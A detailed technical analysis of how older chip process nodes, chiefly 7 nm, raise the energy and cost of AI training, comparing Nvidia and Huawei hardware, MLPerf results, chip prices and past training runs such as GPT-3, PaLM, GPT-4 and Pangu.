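Rubin is less efficient than the B200 in FP16, despite its newer node. Its FP8 peak is 4.4 times its FP16 peak, compared with twice for the H100 and B200, so Nvidia seems to have devoted most of the new silicon to low-precision formats.

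The A100 row matters most for a developer limited to 7 nm. The A100 uses 1.4 times as much energy per operation as Rubin if both train in FP16, and 6.1 times as much if Rubin trains in FP8. The 1.4 figure is within the range of 1.2 to 1.6 that the speedup model gave for 7 nm transistors compared with 3 nm transistors at equal power. The rest of the 6.1 figure comes mainly from Rubin's FP8 circuits rather than its newer process node.

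All these ratios use rated power, the most a chip may draw, and real consumption can be quite different. *Performance and Power* (2024) measured the energy that several Nvidia systems used to train an image-recognition model. The H100 modules were faster than the H100 cards but used a similar amount of energy, although the ratings make the card 1.5 times as efficient. Differences of that size in the table may therefore mean little. Rubin's rating is an especially doubtful guide. Nvidia plans on 40,000 Rubin chips in a 100 MW data centre, or 2,500 watts per chip including processors, network and cooling, so the chips would have to run well below their rated 2,300 watts. If Rubin ran at full speed on 1,800 watts, it would roughly match the B200's efficiency in FP16.

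### How fast efficiency has improved

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that the energy efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs doubles about every two years. Its most efficient chip in FP16 was Meta's MTIA, at 2.1 trillion FLOP/s per watt, compared with 1.4 trillion for the H100. The MTIA has less than a fifth of the H100's peak performance and draws under 100 watts.

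The rate depends on which chips are included. Epoch AI's 2023 hardware report, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, covered all machine-learning GPUs, not only the leading ones, and found a doubling every three years, or about 26% a year. The table above gives about 28% a year from the V100 module to the B200.

These rates are for chips alone. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) divided peak FP16 performance by the power of the whole data centre for the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they opened between 2019 and early 2025. Efficiency grew 1.34-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.25 to 1.43. Almost all of this growth came from newer chips. Cooling and power conversion were already close to ideal and added less than 5% a year.

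At that rate, a developer whose systems are three years behind would use 2.4 times as much energy as the leaders, and one five years behind would use 4.3 times as much. At 40% a year, the multiples would be 2.7 and 5.4. These figures are for using old products, though, and an outside actor could make newly designed chips on an old node.

The supercomputer trend is also less precise than its interval suggests. Pilz and colleagues used reported power where they had it and estimated the rest from the number and type of chips. Summit, the leading system in 2019, had 27,648 V100s and needed 13 MW, or 470 watts per chip. Colossus, the leader in March 2025, had 200,000 H100s and H200s and needed an estimated 300 MW, or 1,500 watts per chip. By those figures, Colossus was 2.5 times as efficient as Summit, compared with about six times under the trend. The two power figures probably don't cover the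 same equipment.

### From the H100 to the B200 on nearly the same node

The B200's process, which Nvidia calls 4 nm, is a refinement of the 5 nm-family process used for the H100. The transistors barely changed, so nearly all of the improvement between the two chips must come from design, packaging and the amount of silicon.

The B200 has 2.3 times the peak FP16 performance and memory bandwidth of the H100 module. It draws 1.4 times as much power, so its performance per watt is 1.6 times as high. Nvidia also listed a 700-watt version, the B100. Exxact, a reseller, gives the B100's peak FP16 performance as 1.8 quadrillion FLOP/s, 1.8 times that of the H100 module, which is also rated at 700 watts.

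Most of the B100's gain over the H100 came from using more silicon. The H100 has one die, while the B100 and B200 have two, each about as large as a lithography machine can print. When two dies share 700 watts, each gets 350 watts and can run at a lower, more efficient voltage. The same effect lets the H100 card keep 76% of the H100 module's peak performance at half its power limit. Two H100 cards together draw 700 watts and reach about 1.5 quadrillion FP16 FLOP/s. The B100 is only a sixth to a fifth faster than that, and this remaining gain came from better circuits, closer packaging and the refined process.

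Nvidia moved from 12 nm to 7 nm between the V100 and the A100. Both cards draw 250 watts and have a single die of similar size, and the A100's FP16 peak is 2.8 times the V100's. The TPU's peak rose by a similar factor of 2.3 when Google moved from 16 nm to 7 nm. According to the scaling table in *Defying Moore*, 7 nm transistors alone allow 1.6 to 2.2 times the compute of 12 nm ones at equal power, depending on how one reads its power row. Nvidia's design changes would then account for the remaining factor of 1.3 to 1.7.

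A new node and a new design together gave 2.8 times the performance at equal power, while a new design with twice the silicon gave 1.8 times. A manufacturer limited to 7 nm can take the second approach, but each chip then needs two large dies instead of one. That lowers the energy penalty but uses up factory capacity faster, which is a poor trade for a country with plenty of electricity and few working chips.

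### Dally's account of Nvidia's gains

In slides from 2023, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, put the improvement in a single Nvidia chip's peak performance at running models at about 1,000 times in ten years, and divided it into four factors. In a talk for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026) at the National University of Singapore, he put the improvement at 5,000 times in 12 years.

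| Source of gain | 2023 talk | 2026 talk |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Instructions that do more work | 12.5 | about 12.5 |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5 (28 nm to 5 nm) | 3 (28 nm to 4 nm) |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Two dies in one chip | – | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | about 5,000 |

Halving the bits in each number cuts the energy of a multiplication to about a quarter, because the circuit has to combine every bit of one number with every bit of the other, as in long multiplication. Nvidia's chips went from 32-bit to 4-bit number formats over the period.

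The second factor is the energy a chip uses to fetch and decode an instruction and fetch the numbers it needs. Dally puts this at about 30 picojoules on an old 45 nm process, against 1.5 picojoules for a single multiplication and addition. In 2017 the V100 introduced an instruction that performs 128 operations on two small matrices at once. The arithmetic for that instruction takes 110 picojoules and the fetching and decoding still take about 30, so most of the energy goes into the arithmetic.

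Dally's account probably understates what smaller transistors did, because he counts only the improvement in performance per watt and not the extra room for circuits. The V100 had 21.1 billion transistors on 815 mm², according to AIwire's *Nvidia’s Mammoth Volta GPU Aims High for AI, HPC* (2017), while each B200 die has 104 billion, according to Exxact. Nvidia could not have fitted all those extra matrix circuits on a 12 nm die. Dally's estimate of 3 times for 28 nm to 4 nm is also hard to reconcile with *Defying Moore*, whose table implies at least 2.3 times between 12 nm and 5 nm alone.

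The credit given to number formats may be too high for training. On the B200, each halving of the bits doubles peak performance, so three halvings give an 8-fold gain, not 32-fold. Developers have also been slower to adopt narrow formats for training than for running finished models, and sparsity does little for training. These gains are also per chip, not per watt. Dally estimated at a 2024 workshop that performance had risen 5,000-fold and efficiency 1,250-fold, according to the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025). This implies that power per chip had quadrupled.

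Even with those corrections, most of the improvement since 2012 did not come from the node. A designer on an older process can use FP8 and matrix instructions just as well, but can gain from them only once. Dally told the workshop that the gains from number formats and complex instructions were largely exhausted and that sparsity was the next thing to try. Nvidia has turned to sparsity with Rubin, and ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes hardware that skips near-zero values as the chip's main new feature for running models.

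### Measured training speeds

The MLPerf benchmarks time real training tasks, so they show how much of each generation's paper advantage a developer gets.

| Step | Ratio of FP16 peaks | Measured speedup |
|---|---|---|
| V100 to A100 | 2.5 to 2.8 | 2.1 (BERT) |
| A100 to H100 | 3.2 | about 2.7 |
| H100 to first Blackwell chips, 2024 | 2.3 | up to 2.2 |
| H100 to Blackwell, 2025 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| GB200 to GB300, 2026 | 1.0 | up to 1.6 |

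Blackwell is the generation that includes the B200, and GB200 and GB300 are rack systems built around its chips. The first measurement is from *Defying Moore*. The second needs explanation. Nvidia advertised that the H100 was up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100, the same ratio that *Defying Moore* quotes for BERT, but this compares the H100 with the first A100 results, from two and a half years earlier. Dally's slides show that software updates had since made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast. If both maxima belong to the same benchmark, the H100 was about 2.7 times as fast as an A100 with current software, including the gain from FP8. In that case, updating the software on existing A100s would have closed most of the advertised gap.

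Salvator's *Peak Training* reports that in the first Blackwell results, each chip trained language models up to 2.2 times as fast as an H100, almost exactly the ratio of their peak speeds. A year later, Nvidia trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 benchmark on 2,560 Blackwell chips in 18.8 minutes, three times as fast as its earlier run on the same number of H100-generation chips. Training in a 4-bit format and other software changes had raised the speed per Blackwell chip by 42% in one round of the benchmark. The older chips were not rerun with new software, so the factor of three probably overstates the hardware gap.

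The GB300 is the clearest example of a misleading peak figure. Its peak in 16-bit arithmetic is the same as the GB200's, yet Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports up to 1.6 times the GB200's performance at equal scale in the June 2026 round. The gain comes from a narrower number format and more memory, not from the transistors. Nvidia also projects that Rubin will train some large models with a quarter as many chips as the GB200. That fourfold reduction is much closer to the ratio of their FP8 peaks (3.5) than to the ratio of their FP16 peaks (1.6).

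Peak FP16 figures overstated the performance gap between chip generations by about a fifth when everyone trained in FP16. They now understate it because the newest chips train in narrower formats. All these results are biased because Nvidia tunes and submits most of them itself.

Companies rarely publish measured energy use, so the energy penalty between generations still has to be estimated mostly from power ratings, which are less conclusive. MLCommons, the consortium that runs MLPerf, released its first energy results for training in June 2024, according to *Congratulations to MLPerf Training on new benchmarks, results and power measurement*. In that round, Sustainable Metal Cloud reported that 512 H100s used 468 kWh on the GPT-3 test. A year later, only Lenovo submitted a power measurement, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark*.

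### Prices and profit margins

In 2023 the A100 and the H100 were both on sale, the A100 for about $12,000 and the H100 for $30,000. The H100's peak performance was 3.2 times as high, but the lower price of the older 7 nm A100 offset most of that difference, so its buyers paid about 27% more per FLOP/s. This is similar to the cost penalty of 1.23 in the worked example.

Epoch AI has two estimates of how fast AI chips' performance per dollar improves. One, from its *Trends in AI* dashboard (updated in November 2026), is 49% a year since 2023. It divides the total peak performance of all AI chips sold each quarter by inflation-adjusted spending on them, counting only the price of the chips themselves. The other estimate is 37% a year and covers leading chips at release. Epoch AI calculates release prices by dividing the cost of a complete Nvidia server by eight, the number of GPUs in it. An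 earlier version of this estimate, in Rahman's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (2024), was around 30%.

The two estimates differ for several reasons. The 49% figure starts in 2023 and depends heavily on when buyers switched to Blackwell. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024 and roughly 100% a year after that. The 49% figure also multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in the format, which favors chips that are unusually fast in FP4. The GB300, for example, scores a third higher per dollar than the GB200, although both have the same peak 16-bit performance. Server prices also include parts that improve more slowly than the GPU. With only 12 quarters of data, the 90% confidence interval for the 49% figure runs from 36% to 66%, so the two estimates barely conflict.

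Neither estimate measures what a node costs. The GB200's chip costs about 1.4 times as much as an H100 did in 2025 and has twice the silicon, so the price per die fell by more than a quarter while the process hardly changed. That makes sense if Nvidia sets prices by what customers will pay. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e gets 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, mainly because the TPU's price is what Google pays its suppliers, not what an outside customer would pay. A government that makes its own chips would also pay close to the cost of production, so Nvidia's prices are a poor guide to what that government would spend.

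Export rules also distort prices. The H20, a version of the H100 that Nvidia cut down for the Chinese market, is made on the same node but offers a third of the H100's peak performance per dollar. The 7 nm A100, two years older than the H100, offered twice the H20's peak performance per dollar.

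## Measurements of Huawei's 7 nm systems

Huawei's systems are better evidence than Nvidia's or Google's of what a developer limited to 7 nm would have to work with because, unlike them, Huawei can't buy TSMC's newest process. But the power figures for Huawei's systems are analysts' estimates, and the most detailed speed measurements come from Huawei itself.

### The Ascend 910C and the CloudMatrix 384

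Huawei's main AI chip in 2025 was the Ascend 910C, which puts two identical processor dies and eight stacks of HBM in one package. Its peak is 780 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, a little under a third of the 2,500 trillion of each Blackwell chip in Nvidia's GB200 systems. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Huawei employees, reports that the 910C calculates in FP16, BF16 and INT8 (8-bit whole numbers) but has no FP8 circuits.

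Huawei makes up for its weaker chips by linking more of them. The CloudMatrix 384 links 384 chips across 16 racks, 12 for computing and four for switches, and software can treat them as one computer. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 links 72 chips in a single rack. The figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, which drew on an analysis by SemiAnalysis. One PFLOP/s is 1,000 trillion FLOP/s.

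| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Peak BF16 (PFLOP/s) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| HBM capacity (TB) | 49.2 | 13.8 | 3.6 |
| HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Power (kW) | 559 | 145 | 3.9 |

SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, can make the 910C's dies on its 7 nm process, but TSMC in Taiwan made most of the early ones. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) wrote in the SemiAnalysis article *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that every 910B and 910C obtained by the US government, the chip-analysis firm TechInsights and others contained TSMC dies. Huawei had got around the sanctions by ordering through another company, Sophgo. The comparison therefore mostly measures TSMC's 7 nm process, and chips from SMIC could be slower or less efficient.

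### An energy penalty of 2.3

The energy penalty follows from the peak performance and power of the two systems:

```
CloudMatrix 384:  559 kW / 300 PFLOP/s = 1.86 kW per PFLOP/s
GB200 NVL72:      145 kW / 180 PFLOP/s = 0.81 kW per PFLOP/s
energy penalty:   1.86 / 0.81          = 2.3
```

This assumes both systems reach the same utilisation. The power figures cover networking and storage as well as the chips, but presumably not the building's cooling.

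SemiAnalysis published two other figures, 2.6 in the subtitle of the article by Patel and colleagues and 2.5 in its text, without explaining the difference. The text also gives a power ratio of 4.1, and 4.1 times the power for 1.67 times the performance does come to 2.5. Getting 2.6 from the same peak performance figures would require the CloudMatrix to draw about 630 kW or Nvidia's rack to draw only about 129 kW. The most likely explanation is that the subtitle uses a different draft of the power estimate. The spread from 2.3 to 2.6 fairly indicates how uncertain the estimate is.

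The number format has a larger effect on the energy penalty. Blackwell chips run twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16, while the 910C gains nothing from FP8. If the Nvidia user trains in FP8 and the Huawei user in BF16, the penalty doubles to 4.6. INT8, which stores whole numbers, helps the 910C run finished models because engineers can measure the range of their values in advance and scale them to fit. It is a poor substitute for FP8 in training, where values vary much more widely.

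Huawei's CloudMatrix does better on memory than on compute. It has 3.6 times the NVL72's memory capacity and 2.1 times its bandwidth, although it uses HBM2E, an older type of memory. It still needs 1.8 times as much power per unit of memory bandwidth and 1.1 times as much per unit of capacity. Because training is partly limited by memory, the CloudMatrix's energy penalty in BF16 should be between 1.8 and 2.3, and closer to 2.3 for language models, whose training is mostly limited by compute.

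### How much of the penalty comes from the node

The CloudMatrix differs from the NVL72 in its network, memory and chip design as well as its transistors. A rough split is possible.

The network is the easiest part to estimate. Nvidia connects the chips in its rack with copper cables, while Huawei uses optical links, which need a module at each end to convert between electrical signals and light. The CloudMatrix has 6,912 of these modules. At about 6.5 watts each, according to a besthub.dev summary of the SemiAnalysis article, they draw 45 kW, or 8% of the system's total power. Without them, the energy penalty would be 2.1.

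A power figure for a newer Huawei system supports that estimate. According to the company press release *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (newswit, 2026), a new kind of optical part replaces 48,000 ordinary modules in a 4,096-chip system and saves more than 550 kW. That is at least 134 watts per chip, compared with the roughly 117 watts per chip that the modules in the CloudMatrix draw on the estimate above.

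The scaling table in *Defying Moore* implies that a circuit at 7 nm uses 1.4 to 2.1 times as much energy per operation as one at 5 nm, depending on how one reads its power row. Dividing the total factor of 2.3 by this range leaves a factor of about 1.1 to 1.6 for everything other than the transistors.

| Cause | Factor in the energy penalty |
|---|---|
| Transistors, 7 nm compared with 5 nm | 1.4 to 2.1 |
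| Optical modules | 1.1 |
| Chip design, memory, processors, switches and the rest | 1.0 to 1.5 |
| Total | 2.3 |

The factor for the transistors alone is probably near the low end of the range, or even below it. The estimate assumes that all of the system's power shrinks with the node, but the power used by memory, power supplies and fans does not.

However, the weak chip indirectly causes some of the other overhead. The CloudMatrix has one general-purpose processor for every two AI chips, as the NVL72 does, but each AI chip does less, so the system has 3.2 times as many general-purpose processors per PFLOP/s. It also has 448 switch chips. Huawei's Eric Xu said in a speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), that copper cables can connect at most two cabinets, so a system that fills 16 racks can't rely on them. A faster chip would let Huawei use fewer racks and shorter cables.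 Better transistors would therefore save more energy than the first row of the table suggests.

The optical network also offsets some of its power use by reducing the time chips spend waiting for one another's results when a model is split across them. A common way to use this waiting time is to overlap two batches of work, so that one computes while the other communicates. Zuo and colleagues found that this sped up text generation on the CloudMatrix by 6 to 9%, compared with a reported 35% on a cluster of H100s. They attribute the difference to the CloudMatrix's faster network, which left less waiting time to recover.

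### Price per PFLOP/s

Chinese buyers reportedly pay about $8.2 million for a CloudMatrix 384, or $27,000 per PFLOP/s. The optical modules account for at most $1.4 million of that if they cost under $200 each, as besthub.dev reports.

The price of an NVL72 is less certain. At $37,000 per chip, a figure derived from Epoch AI's data, its 72 Blackwell chips cost about $2.7 million, or $15,000 per PFLOP/s. The buyer also pays for processors, switches and the rack. If these bring the total to between $3 million and $3.7 million, the price is $17,000 to $21,000 per PFLOP/s.

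| | Price | Per PFLOP/s (BF16) | Huawei's price relative to Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | $8.2 million | $27,000 | – |
| NVL72, chips only | $2.7 million | $15,000 | 1.8 |
| NVL72, complete rack | $3.0 to 3.7 million | $17,000 to $21,000 | 1.3 to 1.6 |

Huawei's buyers pay perhaps one and a half times as much as Nvidia's for the same BF16 performance, and about three times as much if the Nvidia buyer can use FP8. These ratios compare selling prices, not production costs.

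Electricity adds little to these prices. Tom's Hardware reports that power costs as little as $56 per megawatt-hour in some Chinese regions. At that price, running a CloudMatrix at full power for a year costs about $270,000, or 3% of its purchase price.

### Measured speed at running models

All the ratios so far use peak performance. Two sets of results give the 910C's actual speed, but both are for running trained models, not training them.

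Researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, estimated in early 2025 that a 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100. The 910C's peak speed is 79% of the H100's, so the estimate implies that it achieved only about three-quarters as large a share of its peak as the H100 did. The figure is often repeated in policy debates, sometimes carelessly. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations that argues for keeping export controls, McGuire cites it as evidence about training. McGuire also writes that the H100 is 60% better, but the estimate implies that it is about 67% better.

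A few months later, Zuo and colleagues got a better result running DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, on 256 of the chips in a CloudMatrix. They used 96 chips to process users' prompts and 160 to generate the answers. They converted the model to INT8, and it scored about as well as DeepSeek's own version on 16 benchmarks. The table gives speeds in tokens (word fragments) per second per chip. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips.

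| Task | Ascend 910C | H100 | H800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts, ordinary conditions | 5,655 | 6,288 | 4,026 |
| Reading prompts, near-ideal conditions | 6,688 | 7,417 | 7,839 |
| Writing answers | 1,943 | 2,172 | 1,850 to 2,325 |

The 910C ran at about 90% of the H100's speed on all three measures. Its INT8 peak is only about 76% of the H100's FP8 peak, so it reached a larger share of its peak than the H100 did. DeepSeek's researchers had found the opposite.

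Several things could explain the disagreement. Huawei engineers spent months tuning the software for this one model, and the CloudMatrix's network suits it because DeepSeek-R1 constantly sends data between chips. The H100 and H800 results came from other teams, who may have tuned their software less, and the tests used different batch sizes for writing answers. Huawei also had a motive to report strong results, since one of its scientists said the paper was meant to build confidence in Chinese chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working*. A developer with ordinary software should probably expect between 60 and 90%.

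The CloudMatrix uses about 1,460 watts per chip, close to the 1,500 watts per chip estimated for Colossus, a cluster of H100s and H200s. At 90% of the H100's speed, the 910C would use roughly 1.1 times as much energy per token, and at 60%, roughly 1.6 times. The true ratios are probably somewhat higher, because the Colossus figure covers a whole data centre and the CloudMatrix figure covers only the system. In 2025 Huawei was therefore not far behind Nvidia's previous generation on energy, and the penalty of 2.3 came mostly from Nvidia's move to Blackwell.

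Zuo and colleagues did not test an NVL72, so the ratio of 2.3 still rests on peak figures. Huawei's systems could also perform worse when training models than when running them, because training has to keep thousands of chips in step for weeks, and the 910C can't use INT8 in training to make up for its missing FP8 circuits.

### Huawei's newer chips

Huawei began selling its next generation, the Ascend 950, in 2026. It comes in two versions with the same processor die but different memory. The 950PR is for reading prompts and for recommendation systems, and the 950DT is for writing answers and for training. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reported in September that systems built on the 950 were in commercial use. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reported that foreign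 customers could rent them from November 30.

Huawei rates the fastest version of the 950DT at a peak of 547 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, down from 780 trillion for the 910C. But the 950DT has FP8 circuits with a peak of about 1,030 trillion FLOP/s, so a developer who switches from BF16 on the 910C to FP8 on the 950DT gets a third more peak performance per chip. Memory bandwidth rises by a quarter to 4 TB/s, and the links between chips are 2.5 times as fast.

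McGuire suggests that the step backwards is a sign that SMIC is struggling to make powerful chips in quantity, and that TSMC may have made most or all of the 910Cs. That fits the evidence from chip teardowns. But Huawei may also have chosen to devote silicon to connections and narrow number formats, as Nvidia did with Rubin. McGuire's December 2025 article describes SMIC as stuck at 7 nm, but SMIC has since brought out N+3, a denser process that still uses DUV machines and is less dense than TSMC's 5 nm. Xu did not name the 950's process when announcing the chip, and its specifications show no sign of a large gain from a new process.

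Nvidia's chips improved faster over the same period. The next table compares Huawei's best training chip with Nvidia's newest at two dates. The mixed-format columns again assume that chips with FP8 circuits use FP8 and the others use a 16-bit format.

| | Peak per chip, 16-bit | Peak per chip, mixed formats | Energy penalty, 16-bit | Energy penalty, mixed formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell compared with 910C, 2025 | 3.2 | 6.4 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
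| Rubin compared with Ascend 950, late 2026 | 7.3 | 17 | 2.5 | 5.7 |

The energy figures for 2026 are less reliable than those for 2025 because they compare the power ratings of chips rather than whole systems. The Huawei rating is also for the Atlas 350, a card with a cut-down 950PR and a 600-watt limit, and the 950DT might use less energy per operation. But if Rubin reached full speed on 1,800 watts instead of its rated 2,300, the penalty would rise from 5.7 to 7.3. The Atlas 350 needs about 3.4 times as much energy per FP8 operation as the B200, which many developers still use.

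The gap is widening, mainly in the number of chips a developer needs and in the low-precision formats where Nvidia has put its new silicon. The energy penalty in 16-bit arithmetic has barely changed.

Whole systems show the same pattern. In 2025 Xu promised a machine with 8,192 Ascend 950DTs by the end of 2026, and said it would have 56.8 times as many chips as Nvidia's planned Rubin rack and 6.7 times the computing power. That comparison counted each Rubin die separately. Each Rubin chip has two dies, so Huawei needed 114 times as many chips for 6.7 times the performance, or about 17 chips to match one of Nvidia's, which agrees with the table. The machine on sale is much smaller. *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (董 and 白, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, put the maximum for the 950 generation at 1,024 chips, and ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to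 Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) described a demonstration system of that size. In late 2026, the 1,024-chip system has an FP8 peak of about 1,060 PFLOP/s, compared with about 1,270 for a rack of 72 Rubin chips, despite having 14 times as many chips. In 2025 Huawei could beat one Nvidia rack in BF16 with five times as many chips.

Huawei may narrow Nvidia's lead in 2027. It had planned the Ascend 960 for the end of that year, but TechNode reports that the training version, the 960DT, is now due in the first quarter. Huawei has announced a 4,096-chip system with 8,000 PFLOP/s in FP8, or about 2 PFLOP/s per chip. If the system performs as announced, Rubin's lead per chip in FP8 would drop from 17 times to about 9. McGuire had expected Nvidia's lead, measured as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits, to grow from 5 times in late 2025 to 17 times by the second half of 2027.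 That forecast assumed the later date for the 960, so it now looks somewhat too high.

Huawei's longer roadmap gives no sign that it will catch up with Nvidia. Huawei plans to reach 4 PFLOP/s in FP8 with the Ascend 970 at the end of 2028, about five times what a 910C can offer for training. That is an increase of about 1.5 times a year from early 2025, whereas Nvidia's peak FP8 performance per chip rose about 1.7 times a year from the H100 to Rubin.

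## Training runs carried out on older chips

Power ratings and short tests don't show whether thousands of older chips can work together for weeks to train a large model. Developers have already done this several times. OpenAI and Google trained some of the best-known early language models on 12 nm and 7 nm chips, which were the leading edge at the time.

### GPT-3, PaLM and GPT-4

OpenAI trained GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that preceded ChatGPT, on Nvidia's 12 nm V100s in 2020. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez et al., 2021) reports, using OpenAI's measurements, that each chip averaged 24.6 trillion FLOP/s, about 20% of its peak of 125 trillion.

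Google trained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model described in a 2022 paper, on 6,144 of its 7 nm TPU v4 chips for 1,200 hours and on half as many for another 336 hours. The chips reached 46% of their peak speed while training, but the run's total FLOP was only about 30% of what they could have performed at peak over all those hours, presumably because of interruptions.

OpenAI has not disclosed what hardware it used to train GPT-4. SemiAnalysis reported in 2023 that OpenAI had trained the model on about 25,000 of Nvidia's 7 nm A100s for 90 to 100 days. The reported figures are at least consistent with one another, since 25,000 chips running for 95 days at 34% of their peak would perform 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the reported total.

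| Model | Chip | Number of chips | Days | Training compute (FLOP) | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | V100, 12 nm | 10,000 | 15 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 20% |
| PaLM (2022) | TPU v4, 7 nm | 6,144 | 64 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 30 to 46% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | A100, 7 nm | about 25,000 | 90 to 100 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 32 to 36% |

Two of these runs also have usable energy figures. GPT-3 took 1,287 MWh, or 15 picojoules per FLOP. Google's figures for PaLM (378.5 watts per chip, plus 8% for data centre overhead) come to about 3,400 MWh, or 5 picojoules per FLOP. GPT-3, trained on 12 nm chips, therefore used three times as much energy per FLOP as PaLM, trained on 7 nm chips. According to the scaling table in *Defying Moore*, the difference in transistors accounts for a factor of 1.6 to 2.2. The rest must come from chip design, software and the low utilisation of GPT-3's V100s.

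A third run shows how much those other causes matter. In 2019 Google trained a smaller model, T5, on 512 of its 16 nm TPU v3s. By the figures of Patterson and colleagues, it used about 8 picojoules per FLOP, half as much as GPT-3, which ran on V100s made on a slightly newer node. The V100's peak arithmetic per watt was 1.5 times the TPU v3's, but in these training runs the TPU did twice as much per watt as the V100. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because 512 chips are easier to keep busy than 10,000, and most of the people who made it worked at Google. But relying on peak figures gave an error of a factor of three, which is larger than most estimates of the efficiency gain from one node.

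Energy estimates for GPT-4 are much less reliable. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) repeats an outside estimate of 7,200 MWh. Spread over the reported 25,000 chips for 95 days, that would be 126 watts per chip, including cooling. Even the low-power A100 card is rated at 250 watts. Either the energy figure is far too low or the cluster was much smaller than reported.

### The size of current frontier runs

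The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3, 200 times as much as PaLM and 24 times as much as GPT-4. OpenAI's reported A100 cluster would have needed about six years to complete the run.

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's count. If the largest run had kept growing at that rate after Grok 4, it would be close to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. Companies now disclose less, so a run of that size could exist without outsiders knowing. But some of the apparent slowdown is real. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although it expected GPT-6 to use more.

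Anthropic gave a much lower figure in December 2026. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, in many cases far less, and that these included models that had pushed the frontier forward. His statement accompanied *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by the company's chief science officer. The article divides training into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and a second stage, often called post-training, in which reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and behave as an assistant. McCandlish's figure covers both stages, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

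Earlier outside estimates were higher. Epoch AI estimated 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the 2025 model Claude Opus 4, but labelled the figure "speculative". Vladimir Nesov had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for the Opus 4 series and now thinks the figure was lower. He also points out that "most" doesn't rule out higher figures for the largest models, Fable and Mythos, and guesses about 3 × 10²⁶ for the first version of Fable 5. The number format is also uncertain, and it could change how long a run takes by a factor of two.

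| Model | Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) as a multiple | A run of 10²⁶ FLOP as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1,600 | 320 |
| PaLM | 200 | 40 |
| GPT-4 | 24 | 5 |

The right-hand column is more encouraging for a developer with older chips. OpenAI's 2022 cluster could do 10²⁶ FLOP in about 14 months, and five such clusters could do it in three months. backslashN thinks this is a problem for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored ones could become dangerous sooner than plans such as Plan A assume. Nesov replies that the risk depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need.

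### Pangu and GLM

Huawei has trained its Pangu models on its own chips since 2021, when it used 2,048 chips to train a 200-billion-parameter model. Two technical reports from 2025 describe much larger runs.

*Pangu Ultra* (2025) covers a 135-billion-parameter model that Huawei trained on 8,192 Ascend chips with 13.2 trillion tokens of text. The team reached about 43% utilisation before its later improvements. A common rule puts training compute at six FLOP per parameter per token, two for running the model forwards and four for working out the corrections:

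```
6 × 135 billion parameters × 13.2 trillion tokens ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP
```

That is half of GPT-4's reported total. Each chip had 64 gigabytes of memory, half as much as a 910C, so it was probably a single-die chip with about half the 910C's peak speed. At that speed and 43% utilisation, the run would have taken about three months, roughly as long as GPT-4's.

*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a model with 718 billion parameters, trained on about 6,000 Ascend chips. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Such models can need less than a tenth of the energy of ordinary ones for the same accuracy, according to Patterson and colleagues, but the chips have to exchange more data. Utilisation was 30.0% after the team reduced that traffic. The report says the model performs about as well as DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025.

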